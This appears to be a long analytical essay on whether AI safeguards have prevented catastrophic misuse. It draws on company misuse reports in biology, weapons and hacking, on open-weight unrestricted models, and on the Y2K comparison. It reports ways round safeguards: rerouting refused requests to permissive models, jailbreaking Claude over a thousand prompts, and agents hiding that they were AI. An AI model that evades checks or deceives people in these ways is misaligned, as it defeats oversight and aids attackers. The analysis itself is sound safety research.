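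The public usually can't see what happens after a block or a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account for activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application involving chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed to alter the virus at a military research institute, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system.

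Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts, helped take down the networks behind them, and told the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days, and then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya research went ahead, and Claude helped edit the results.

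The classifier worked, blocking every exchange connected with the original application. But the project continued, and its members were soon using AI again despite the block and the ban. The operator's return and the switch to other models are direct evidence of displacement, though among scientists with institutional backing. A lone attacker might not have anyone to restore their access.

Anthropic's weapons cases include a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of missile, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group used Claude in place of software engineers, with some copies writing the guidance software and others doing research or checking the code. Anthropic does not name the group, but Juelich has described the Houthis using the same coding tool for rocket guidance. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's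 requests.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members asked Claude why it had. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

The rocket's failure is not evidence that the safeguards worked, because test rockets often fail. Claude's help may have let the group reach a test sooner. The refusals and the ban may each have slowed the work, but Anthropic saw only part of the programme and gives no estimate of the delay.

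### Restricted access to stronger models

Companies can also limit a model's most dangerous abilities to people they have vetted, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. Even without vetting users, a company can protect its stronger models more heavily than its weaker ones. Another of Anthropic's biology cases is the best public evidence that this difference in protection affects a project.

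A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its more capable models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited, mainly clerical, and substantially lower than a more capable model would have given.

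"Clerical" seems to understate help that included designing studies and deciding which experiments mattered most. Still, the researcher plausibly got less from these models than from better ones. So in this case a safeguard probably reduced the total help a project received, beyond just blocking a request. Anthropic says that the research plan was at a very early stage. It could not see whether the researcher also used another company's model, and it does not claim that the research stopped.

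Anthropic's classifiers did much less in the other three biology cases. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a whole grant application, in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. In the last two cases, which involved venoms and toxins, the classifiers did little to impede the researchers. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. A new compound might become a painkiller or a poison, and a classifier can't reliably detect which one the user wants.

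Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in the five cases intended harm. They were already trained, and most had links to state institutions or state research programmes. The cases are therefore weak evidence about the beginners whom most warnings describe, and no evidence about what someone who wants to commit mass murder does after a refusal.

The company concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes something similar for specialised tools, such as programs that design proteins. It recommends several tiers of access based on each tool's risk, with criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user and ways of verifying them. A trusted user can still be dangerous. If the FBI was right about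 who sent the anthrax letters, the sender would have passed almost any check of his credentials.

AI agents are making restrictions on specialised tools harder to enforce. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether barriers built into biological tools could stop AI agents from operating them for non-experts. The barriers were ineffective against today's agents, largely because several leading models did not reveal that they were AI. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) argues that coding agents could also help people modify harmful biological tools or build their own. Controlling access to the original tools would then offer less protection than it does now.

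### Anthropic's interest in its own account

Anthropic has reasons to present its safeguards favourably. It sells Claude, and customers and governments are more likely to trust a company that catches misuse. Its account also supports the trusted-user programmes it wants to run, and describes some other companies' models as more permissive. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents in the biology cases to avoid exposing the scientists to harm, so outsiders cannot check most of the details.

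Anthropic's disclosures are easier to believe when they embarrass the company. It had little to gain from admitting that an operator it had banned was back within days, or that Claude wrote much of the code that sent refused requests to other models. Its estimate that the bird flu researcher received little uplift favors the company, so that estimate needs more independent support.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases either, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new rather than typical. It also misses anyone who hid well enough or never used Claude. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often less sophisticated. Detected cases therefore tend to make attackers look less skilled, and monitoring more effective, than they really are.

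Anthropic says that the biology cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat caused by Claude's help. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it regards as adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its decision to report this suggests that it was not only trying to frighten readers.

### Defences outside AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, because a model usually lacks the context to recognise harm. A marketing department and a criminal who wants to steal passwords may ask for the same persuasive email. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the criminal, because they can check the sender and the link. These defences also protect people from attacks that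 involve no AI.

The closest equivalent for engineered viruses is the screening of DNA orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually buy pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier. Many suppliers use software to compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If there is a match, staff can ask who the customer is and why they need the DNA, and can refuse the order. The screening is the same whichever chatbot the customer used, if any, so switching to a less protected model does not help them.

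The screening also has gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and turning them into a virus would have required considerable skill, but the screening still failed about as thoroughly as the chatbots' safeguards did in GAO's test. Screening would also not stop someone who already has a pathogen, as the sender of the anthrax letters did.

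Police work covers more kinds of attack than AI safeguards do. Officers can learn of a plot from an informer, a worried relative or a suspicious purchase, and GovAI's study of bomb plots found that police foil a large share of them. Monitoring by AI companies can help if someone passes on the right information in time. A ban alone, like OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker, only takes away a chatbot, and someone still has to find the person and intervene to prevent an attack.

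Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where an attacker has to buy something traceable, recruit people or get through a defended system. It is weaker for crude attacks with ordinary materials, which police may have little chance to notice, and for attacks where the chatbot conversation is the earliest warning. The GAO investigators asked chatbots for help with crude attacks like these. After the chatbots failed to stop such a plan, outside defences would have had to, and GAO did not test whether they would.

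DNA screening and police work predate chatbots, so if they stop most attackers, they help explain why attacks were rare both before and after 2022. That would be a success for safeguards in the broad sense, but the lack of catastrophes would not show that refusals or classifiers had made any difference.

### Have safeguards already prevented a catastrophe?

Nobody has published a case showing that an AI company's safeguards prevented a catastrophe. Such a case would have to involve someone who intended mass harm, had the other means to cause it, failed because of the safeguards, and had no equally good alternative. Anthropic did not establish harmful intent in its biology cases, the Yemen group kept working despite many refusals, and GAO's investigators were only posing as attackers.

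Police and intelligence services may know of cases they can't discuss, and people who quietly give up leave little trace. The lack of a published example is therefore only weak evidence that safeguards have prevented no misuse.

Until about May 2025, AI models probably could not give a beginner much help with a biological weapon, so safeguards had little misuse to prevent. In Righetti's risk model, more capable AI without safeguards adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. If safeguards removed all of that extra risk, the chance that they have prevented an epidemic since May 2025 is roughly 1.4%, and no more than about 18% even at the top of his range.

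These figures assume that models have already had the abilities in his scenario. The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that, so the real chance is probably lower. The figures also leave out bombs, chemical weapons and hacking. But they suggest that even without biological safeguards, AI misuse would probably not have caused an epidemic yet.

AISI expects safeguards to delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, but it does not claim that they prevent catastrophes. Other developers, including those that release open-weight models, eventually catch up. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can improve other defences. Its length varies. For hacking, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A few months is enough time to fix some software,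 but probably not to get every DNA supplier to screen its orders properly.

Safeguards can still be worth having before they have prevented anything. If they halved the risk that more capable AI adds in Righetti's model, they would save an average of 6,000 lives a year, but in nearly every year there would be no epidemics with or without them.

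## What happened where safeguards were missing

If refusals and monitoring have been holding attackers back, misuse should be more common where those defences are weak. The spread of open-weight models has created a rough natural experiment to check this. Anyone can download such a model and run it where its developer can't monitor it, and people have published thousands of copies advertised as unrestricted.

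### Measuring marginal risk

A harmful answer from an unprotected model adds to the danger only if the person could not have got the same help as easily elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for estimating how much open-weight models add to a risk, compared with closed models or older technology. The table follows the paper's worked example, fake sexual images of real people.

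| Step | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat and who is behind it | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Establish the risk without open models | People had long used Photoshop, and a Telegram bot using older techniques had produced over 100,000 images of women |
| 3. List the existing defences | Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
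| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | Non-experts can now make images of specific people, and several real cases have caused clear harm |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk | The models can run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but cracking down on versions built for this purpose is |
| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | People will go on misusing models that are already public, whatever safeguards later ones have |

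Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here. Developers of closed image models could block such requests, but users of open models could easily get around the guardrails, and a vast amount of abuse followed within about two years. Many people wanted to make these images, and making them required little skill and no laboratory. Missing safeguards can therefore quickly lead to visible harm when many people have a motive and the task is easy.

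For biological weapons, the same method stops at the fourth step for lack of evidence that open models add to the risk. The models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet, and the planning trials by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant advantage from AI. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier analyses of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that nobody had done the research needed to measure the risk, not that the risk was low.

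The risk an unrestricted model adds also depends on what it is compared with, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. Four leading chatbots helped GAO's investigators plan attacks, so an unrestricted model may add little for someone planning a bombing. It could add more in biology, where some closed models have much stronger protection.

### How far open models trail closed ones

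An unprotected model is a fair test of the safeguards explanation only if it has the dangerous ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it uses to measure this, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

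AISI estimated that, as of July, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is based mainly on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the tests.

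Other estimates of the gap are longer. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from a US government testing centre, put that open model about eight months behind overall, according to NIST's May 2026 summary. AISI had put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers tune their models to do well on them. In October, Epoch estimated that open models were six to seven months behind on hacking.

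AISI warns against applying its figure to other abilities, so any date for biology is rough. On Epoch's general index, an open model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scores slightly above Claude Opus 4, whose release prompted Anthropic's first precautions over known weapons. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores slightly above o3, which outperformed most expert virologists. Both leads are smaller than the index's margin of error, and a general score is a poor measure of skill in virology. If the scores are roughly right, people have been able to download models with similar general ability for 10 to 16 months.

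Cost would not have stopped many would-be attackers. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with about $85 for a leading Claude model.

Judgements about marginal risk also become unreliable as models improve. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from open models as low for finding software flaws automatically, partly because they knew of no attackers who had succeeded at it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by late October 2026, Epoch had used GLM-5.3 to turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the repairs, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers rather than criminals made these attacks, but the results show that the ability exists.

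### Many unrestricted models, little sign of terrorists using them

An October 2026 study by Tech Against Terrorism found that Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories (project pages) advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the study found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using such models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

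The count is better evidence of supply than of demand. One model can appear in many repositories, and a model advertised as unrestricted may still refuse requests or work poorly. For scale, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which counted differently, puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000. People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with Chinese open-weight models because advanced closed ones had treated its requests as an attack.

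The study also tested how models responded to 627 requests that a terrorist might make. Of the 134 models it ranked, 81 gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice and two passed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). One complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model, a strict standard that makes the difference between protected and unprotected copies more informative. A small model that Meta released in 2024 scored 97 out of 100 for safety, while a copy stripped of its safeguards scored about 3. All 13 stripped models in the study failed.

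A low safety score does not mean a model is dangerous. Tech Against Terrorism checked whether a model gave the requested information, but did not test whether anyone could use it. A weak model without restrictions may score poorly because it answers every question about a biological weapon, even if most of its answers are wrong.

A self-described Nazi made the one confirmed extremist chatbot by giving an unrestricted model a persona, and charged $14.88 for it, a number with meaning for neo-Nazis. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and toxins. The headline of LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* is about extremists stripping chatbots to help plan attacks, but the article links no attack to this chatbot. A possible second case is a pro-ISIS chat that the Counter Extremism Project described in January 2026, in which a user had allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. The project's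 summary gives no sign that an attack followed.

### What this does to the safeguards explanation

These findings make it harder to argue that refusals are holding back many determined attackers, who have had thousands of alternatives to choose from. In the known plots and attacks, investigators have mostly named ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, and former Boko Haram members also named mainstream systems. Attackers may not have needed anything else. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that around a third of responses from 27 leading models gave usable help beyond an easy web search. If ordinary chatbots already helped, their refusals cannot have been the main thing preventing catastrophic bombings.

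People who credit safeguards can reply that open models lacked the dangerous abilities until recently. This is a good reply for biology and advanced hacking, but not for bombs. It also weakens the case for safeguards, because if even an unrestricted model could not have helped with a biological weapon in 2024, the refusals of that year's closed models were not preventing one either, except perhaps to the extent that closed models were a few months ahead.

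They can also point out that nobody sees what people ask a model running on their own computer. Outsiders learned about Boko Haram's AI teams only when Juelich interviewed former members, about three years after the teams began. Private use could therefore explain why so few plots have come to light. But police can search an arrested plotter's laptop, and an attack that killed more than 50 people would be obvious even if its planners' use of AI stayed hidden.

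The time has also been short. In the invented world with many attackers and strong safeguards, removing the safeguards would lead to an average of one catastrophe a year. If all the would-be attackers had switched to capable open models 10 to 16 months ago, there would still be a 26–43% chance of no catastrophe so far. In that case, the absence of a catastrophe would make this world two to four times less plausible compared with one where catastrophes are very rare with or without safeguards. If only one in ten had switched, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 90%, and the absence of one would be almost no evidence about which world we live in.

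That last possibility is realistic, because people who give up after a refusal may not know that unrestricted models exist, or may not trust a stranger's download. Persistent attackers would not always need a model with its safeguards removed. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates for hazardous biology requests differed by more than 90 percentage points across the 52 models SecureBio tested.

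A narrower safeguards explanation remains plausible, in which refusals stop people who are easily discouraged and closed models keep the newest abilities from more determined people for a few months. But it implies far fewer prevented attacks than the claim that safeguards are stopping many would-be attackers.

### Two meanings of the prevention paradox

In 1981, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a prevention paradox in which a measure can bring large benefits to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. He did not mean that successful precautions make warnings look false.

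Rose's paradox arises because a large group at low risk can have more cases than a small group at high risk. If a million people each have a 0.1% chance of a heart attack in a year, and another 10,000 each have a 3% chance, the larger group will have about 1,000 heart attacks and the smaller one about 300. Preventing most of the heart attacks therefore means treating many people who would never have had one. This is consistent with heart disease being dangerous, and researchers can measure the benefit by comparing treated and untreated groups.

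His version has a counterpart in AI, where a classifier that screens every biology question inconveniences many harmless scientists to stop a very few dangerous people. The popular version is a causal claim, so supporting it requires showing that the danger was real, that warnings led to precautions, and that the precautions prevented the harm.

### The year-2000 computer problem

The best-known test of the popular version is the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so computers might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and businesses spent an estimated $300 billion or so preparing, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. When the date came, there were only minor problems.

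The Australian economist John Quiggin recalls that everyone then claimed to have been right (Quiggin, in *Y2K*). Sceptics said there had never been much danger, and people who had worked on the repairs took credit for preventing it. Bruce McConnell, who directed an international centre set up to coordinate the work, said that millions of officials, managers and technicians had averted a crisis (USINFO (2000)). It would have been very hard to tell who was right from the United States alone, because nearly every large organisation there had prepared.

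Preparation for Y2K varied widely between countries. In 1999, a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Governments advised against travel to Italy and Russia and withdrew non-essential embassy staff. Russia and South Korea had done little to prepare, yet neither suffered the expected disruption.

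The committee acknowledged in its final report that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". One reason it gave was that Americans had lacked accurate information about how much other countries depended on computers and how well they had prepared (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath*). The outcome in a country with few computers is weak evidence of what would have happened in an unprepared United States. The committee's chairman, Bob Bennett, also said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Underreporting could have hidden problems such as a faulty payroll system, but hardly a national power cut.

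Comparing organisations avoids some of these difficulties. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs. Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) reports that none had serious problems. They were in rich countries and relied heavily on computers, so they did not escape because they had little to lose. However, the new financial year mainly tested their accounting software, not their factory machinery. Small businesses that had done nothing also escaped the widespread failures many people expected.

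Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, replied that the spending was like fire insurance and that companies which had done nothing were lucky. Luck could explain a few escapes, but if each of ten unprepared countries had a one-in-three chance of serious disruption, the chance that all ten would avoid it is under 2%. This calculation assumes that the countries' risks were independent. They were not, because many countries used the same software, and a supplier's repair could protect customers who had done nothing.

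The comparisons are consistent with a real fault. Guenier says that many date errors occurred and that repair work kept them small. According to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, serious social disruption could have followed without the progress of the previous six months. But the forecasts for people who had not prepared were badly wrong, which suggests that much of the work elsewhere prevented less than its supporters believed. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected. That conclusion is reasonable, but it would have been harder to reach in 1998, when nobody knew which repairs mattered.

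### Does AI offer a similar comparison?

Unrestricted open models are the closest AI equivalent to a country that did not prepare for Y2K, but they make a much less clear comparison. Whether a company's computers failed depended largely on its own software and repairs. An attacker in a country with strict AI rules, however, can download a model from anywhere, so comparing countries would reveal little. Researchers have to compare models instead, and they often cannot tell which one an attacker used.

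Y2K also fell on a known date, so thousands of unprepared organisations were exposed to it within a single day. Forecasters expected many of them to fail, so their survival was strong evidence. AI misuse could happen at any time, and experts who expect less than one AI-assisted catastrophe a decade would expect none in the short time that capable open models have existed, with or without safeguards.

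Fake sexual images come closest to a fair test of what happens without safeguards, because abusers had a strong motive and needed little skill. Unprotected models did cause the predicted harm. The same might not happen with biological weapons, because few people have a motive to use them and the practical work is hard.

### Did the 2023 warnings lead to safeguards?

Governments and companies clearly spent money on Y2K because of the warnings. For AI, even the link between warnings and safeguards is uncertain. Amodei's July 2023 testimony described guardrails that Anthropic had already added, so it did not cause them. When Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it cited its own test results as the reason. A company that worries about misuse is likely both to issue warnings and to build safeguards, so the two can occur together without one causing the other.

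The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 is a better candidate for something the warnings influenced. It called for better screening of DNA purchases and, as Kapoor and colleagues note, required a government report on the benefits and risks of open models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden signed the order six months after Casagrande showed officials his box of test tubes, so the warnings plausibly had some influence, but the timing doesn't show that they caused it. No public evidence seems to tie any company's refusals or classifiers to the warnings of 2023.

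To invoke the prevention paradox, its supporters would need to show both that the warnings led to safeguards and that those safeguards stopped an attack. In 2023 and 2024 there was probably little biological misuse to stop, so the not-yet explanation is a better defence of the warnings for those years.

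## Hacking as a comparison case

Hacking is a better test of the not-yet explanation than biology, because many people already hack, they need no laboratory, and they often learn within seconds whether an attempt has worked. If the limits of AI were all that held hackers back, serious misuse should have begun soon after AI could do the work. It began in 2025 and spread within months, but none of the known attacks has become a catastrophe.

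### The first AI-run intrusions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

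People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, which passwords to use and what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This account relies on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic did not name the victims.

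The next large case began that December. According to the Israeli company Gambit Security, someone spent about ten weeks using Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and copy tax, vehicle, property and civil records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives Gambit's estimate that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. An OpenAI model turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports.

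The attacker wrote more than 1,000 prompts, roughly 100 a week, and had to get past Claude's refusals. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* understates this human work by describing the attacker as simply giving the chatbots tasks and leaving them to work out the steps.

Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude, and both AI companies banned the accounts, so somebody almost certainly did misuse the models. The extent of the theft is less certain. ThePrint's *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter data* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article, reports that the tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its logs, the electoral institute had not identified a breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that it had been breached. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, while Gambit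 said ChatGPT had advised on moving through the networks. Gambit also had a reason to make its findings sound dramatic, because it published them while announcing that it had raised $61 million.

Monterrey's water utility also said it had detected no intrusions, but it was referring to the second half of 2025. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, dates the break-in there to January 2026. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude recognised a server connected to the industrial equipment and picked it out as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude then tried a long list of likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further. Dragos studied material that Gambit had recovered, so its analysis is a second opinion on the same evidence, not an independent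 discovery of the attack.

### From one state group to lone activists

Companies tend to publicise their most striking cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most were therefore using AI to prepare for attacks, and far fewer for the work that follows a break-in.

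The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Each rating combines the threat the user posed, how much Claude helped, and the actual or possible harm, so it does not predict whether an attack would succeed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably favoured the most active users. The accounts are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

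By September 2026, Anthropic had found GTG-1002's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

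GTG-1002's campaign and the lone activist's were only six to eight months apart. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers need years to adopt new technology, at least when the technology is software and much of it is free to download. But as with its biology cases, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, not because they were typical.

### October and November 2026

In October, the security company TrendAI published an analysis of three hacking campaigns, one of which used 44 AI agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free AI hacking tool, since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets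 people with little technical expertise attack several targets at once.

Three days later, Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google had found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system compared software before and after security updates, worked out what flaw each update had fixed, and wrote code to attack anyone who had not yet installed that update. It could then launch the attack without waiting for a person.

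People still built the system and started it. Google inferred from activity on the server that these people were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites (Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*). "Fully automated" therefore describes how the system found and exploited flaws, and doesn't mean that AI decided whom to attack or why. The finding comes only from Google, which sells AI security products.

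Two governments also confirmed attacks that month. Switzerland reported its first five attacks using AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). India's computer emergency team warned of AI-assisted attacks that exploited companies' routine procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

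*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. There were five in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The database rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, but only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. Growing public interest would increase these totals even if the number of attacks stayed the same. It less easily explains why the share of cases in which AI carried out attack work itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026.

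The sequence fits the not-yet explanation, but misuse began earlier than capability tests would have suggested. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack until April 2026, about seven months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. The simulation required a model to do everything alone, whereas GTG-1002's operators could check Claude's work and make the important decisions. Tests of AI working alone can therefore be late to show what people can do with its help.

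### Why none became a catastrophe

Some of the harm may be hidden. Gambit says the attacker in the Mexican case took 195 million taxpayer records, which is more than Mexico's population, so they must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. If criminals used the records for fraud, an average loss of a little over $5 per record would total a billion dollars. Nobody has shown that such fraud occurred, and the losses would be hard to trace to one theft.

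Hacks that clearly cost a billion dollars or more are rare, but they happen. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. In 2024, criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which handles medical payments in the United States, and its owner put the cost at about $3 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in any of these attacks.

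Three such attacks in ten years would be a rate of 0.3 a year. If AI had tripled that rate from September 2025, adding 0.6 attacks a year, there would still be a 48% chance of no additional attack by December 2026. The short time since AI-run intrusions began could therefore alone explain the absence, even if AI had already made billion-dollar hacks much more common.

Attackers' aims also limit the damage they do. A spy usually wants the victim's network to keep running, and an extortionist wants a victim who can pay. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that the attacker in Mexico had enough access to delete all the data and leave the systems unrecoverable. If he is right, the agencies' defences had failed, and the agencies escaped worse damage because the attacker wanted identities.

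But people who only want money can still cause enormous damage. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare received a ransom of about $22 million, less than a hundredth of what the attack cost the company's owner. Other attackers want disruption for its own sake. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico article, mentions a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration that some people blame on Iran, but it does not say that the attackers used AI.

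A hacker would usually have to interfere with physical equipment to kill more than 50 people. Dragos has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems, and judges that current models offer no new abilities specific to industrial equipment. But the models do make it easier for someone without industrial knowledge to find such equipment, as Claude did in Monterrey.

There is less evidence that defenders' own AI has prevented a catastrophe. In August 2026, OpenAI gave approved security workers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it said had found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser. Google fixed them, but nobody can tell whether an attacker would have found them first. In Monterrey, the defence that held was a password Claude couldn't guess. AI may also be making defenders' work harder. According to the newsletter Big Technology, security workers called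 one month "Black October" because AI was exposing flaws faster than many organisations could fix them.

Restrictions on the strongest models probably helped more. All the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards, although it could have missed some. Attackers therefore mostly used AI weaker than the best available, and the record of 2025 and 2026 does not show what they would do with a model like Mythos.

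Organisations can also recover from most attacks by restoring their data and rebuilding their systems, which Simpson expected to take weeks to months in Mexico. But recovery limits the damage only if the backups are intact, and the French-speaking activist infected one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the attacker back in.

### "Where Do All the Attacks Go?"

In 2011, Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft asked why most of the internet's roughly two billion users got through each year unharmed, even though most had some weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a password based on a pet's name.

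Florêncio and Herley's explanation in "Where Do All the Attacks Go?" is that security experts usually imagine an attacker who studies one person and needs to find only one weakness. Criminals who attack people in bulk can't afford to do that. Their attacks have to pay on average across everyone they try:

expected profit = number of targets × chance of success × average gain − total cost

A criminal who learns the name of someone's dog might be able to get into that person's bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts it opened were worth, so criminals don't attack even the people this would work on. An attack can also not be worth making because too many criminals are competing for the same victims, or because another method earns more. People who take no precautions are protected when enough other people do, because the whole attack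 becomes unprofitable.

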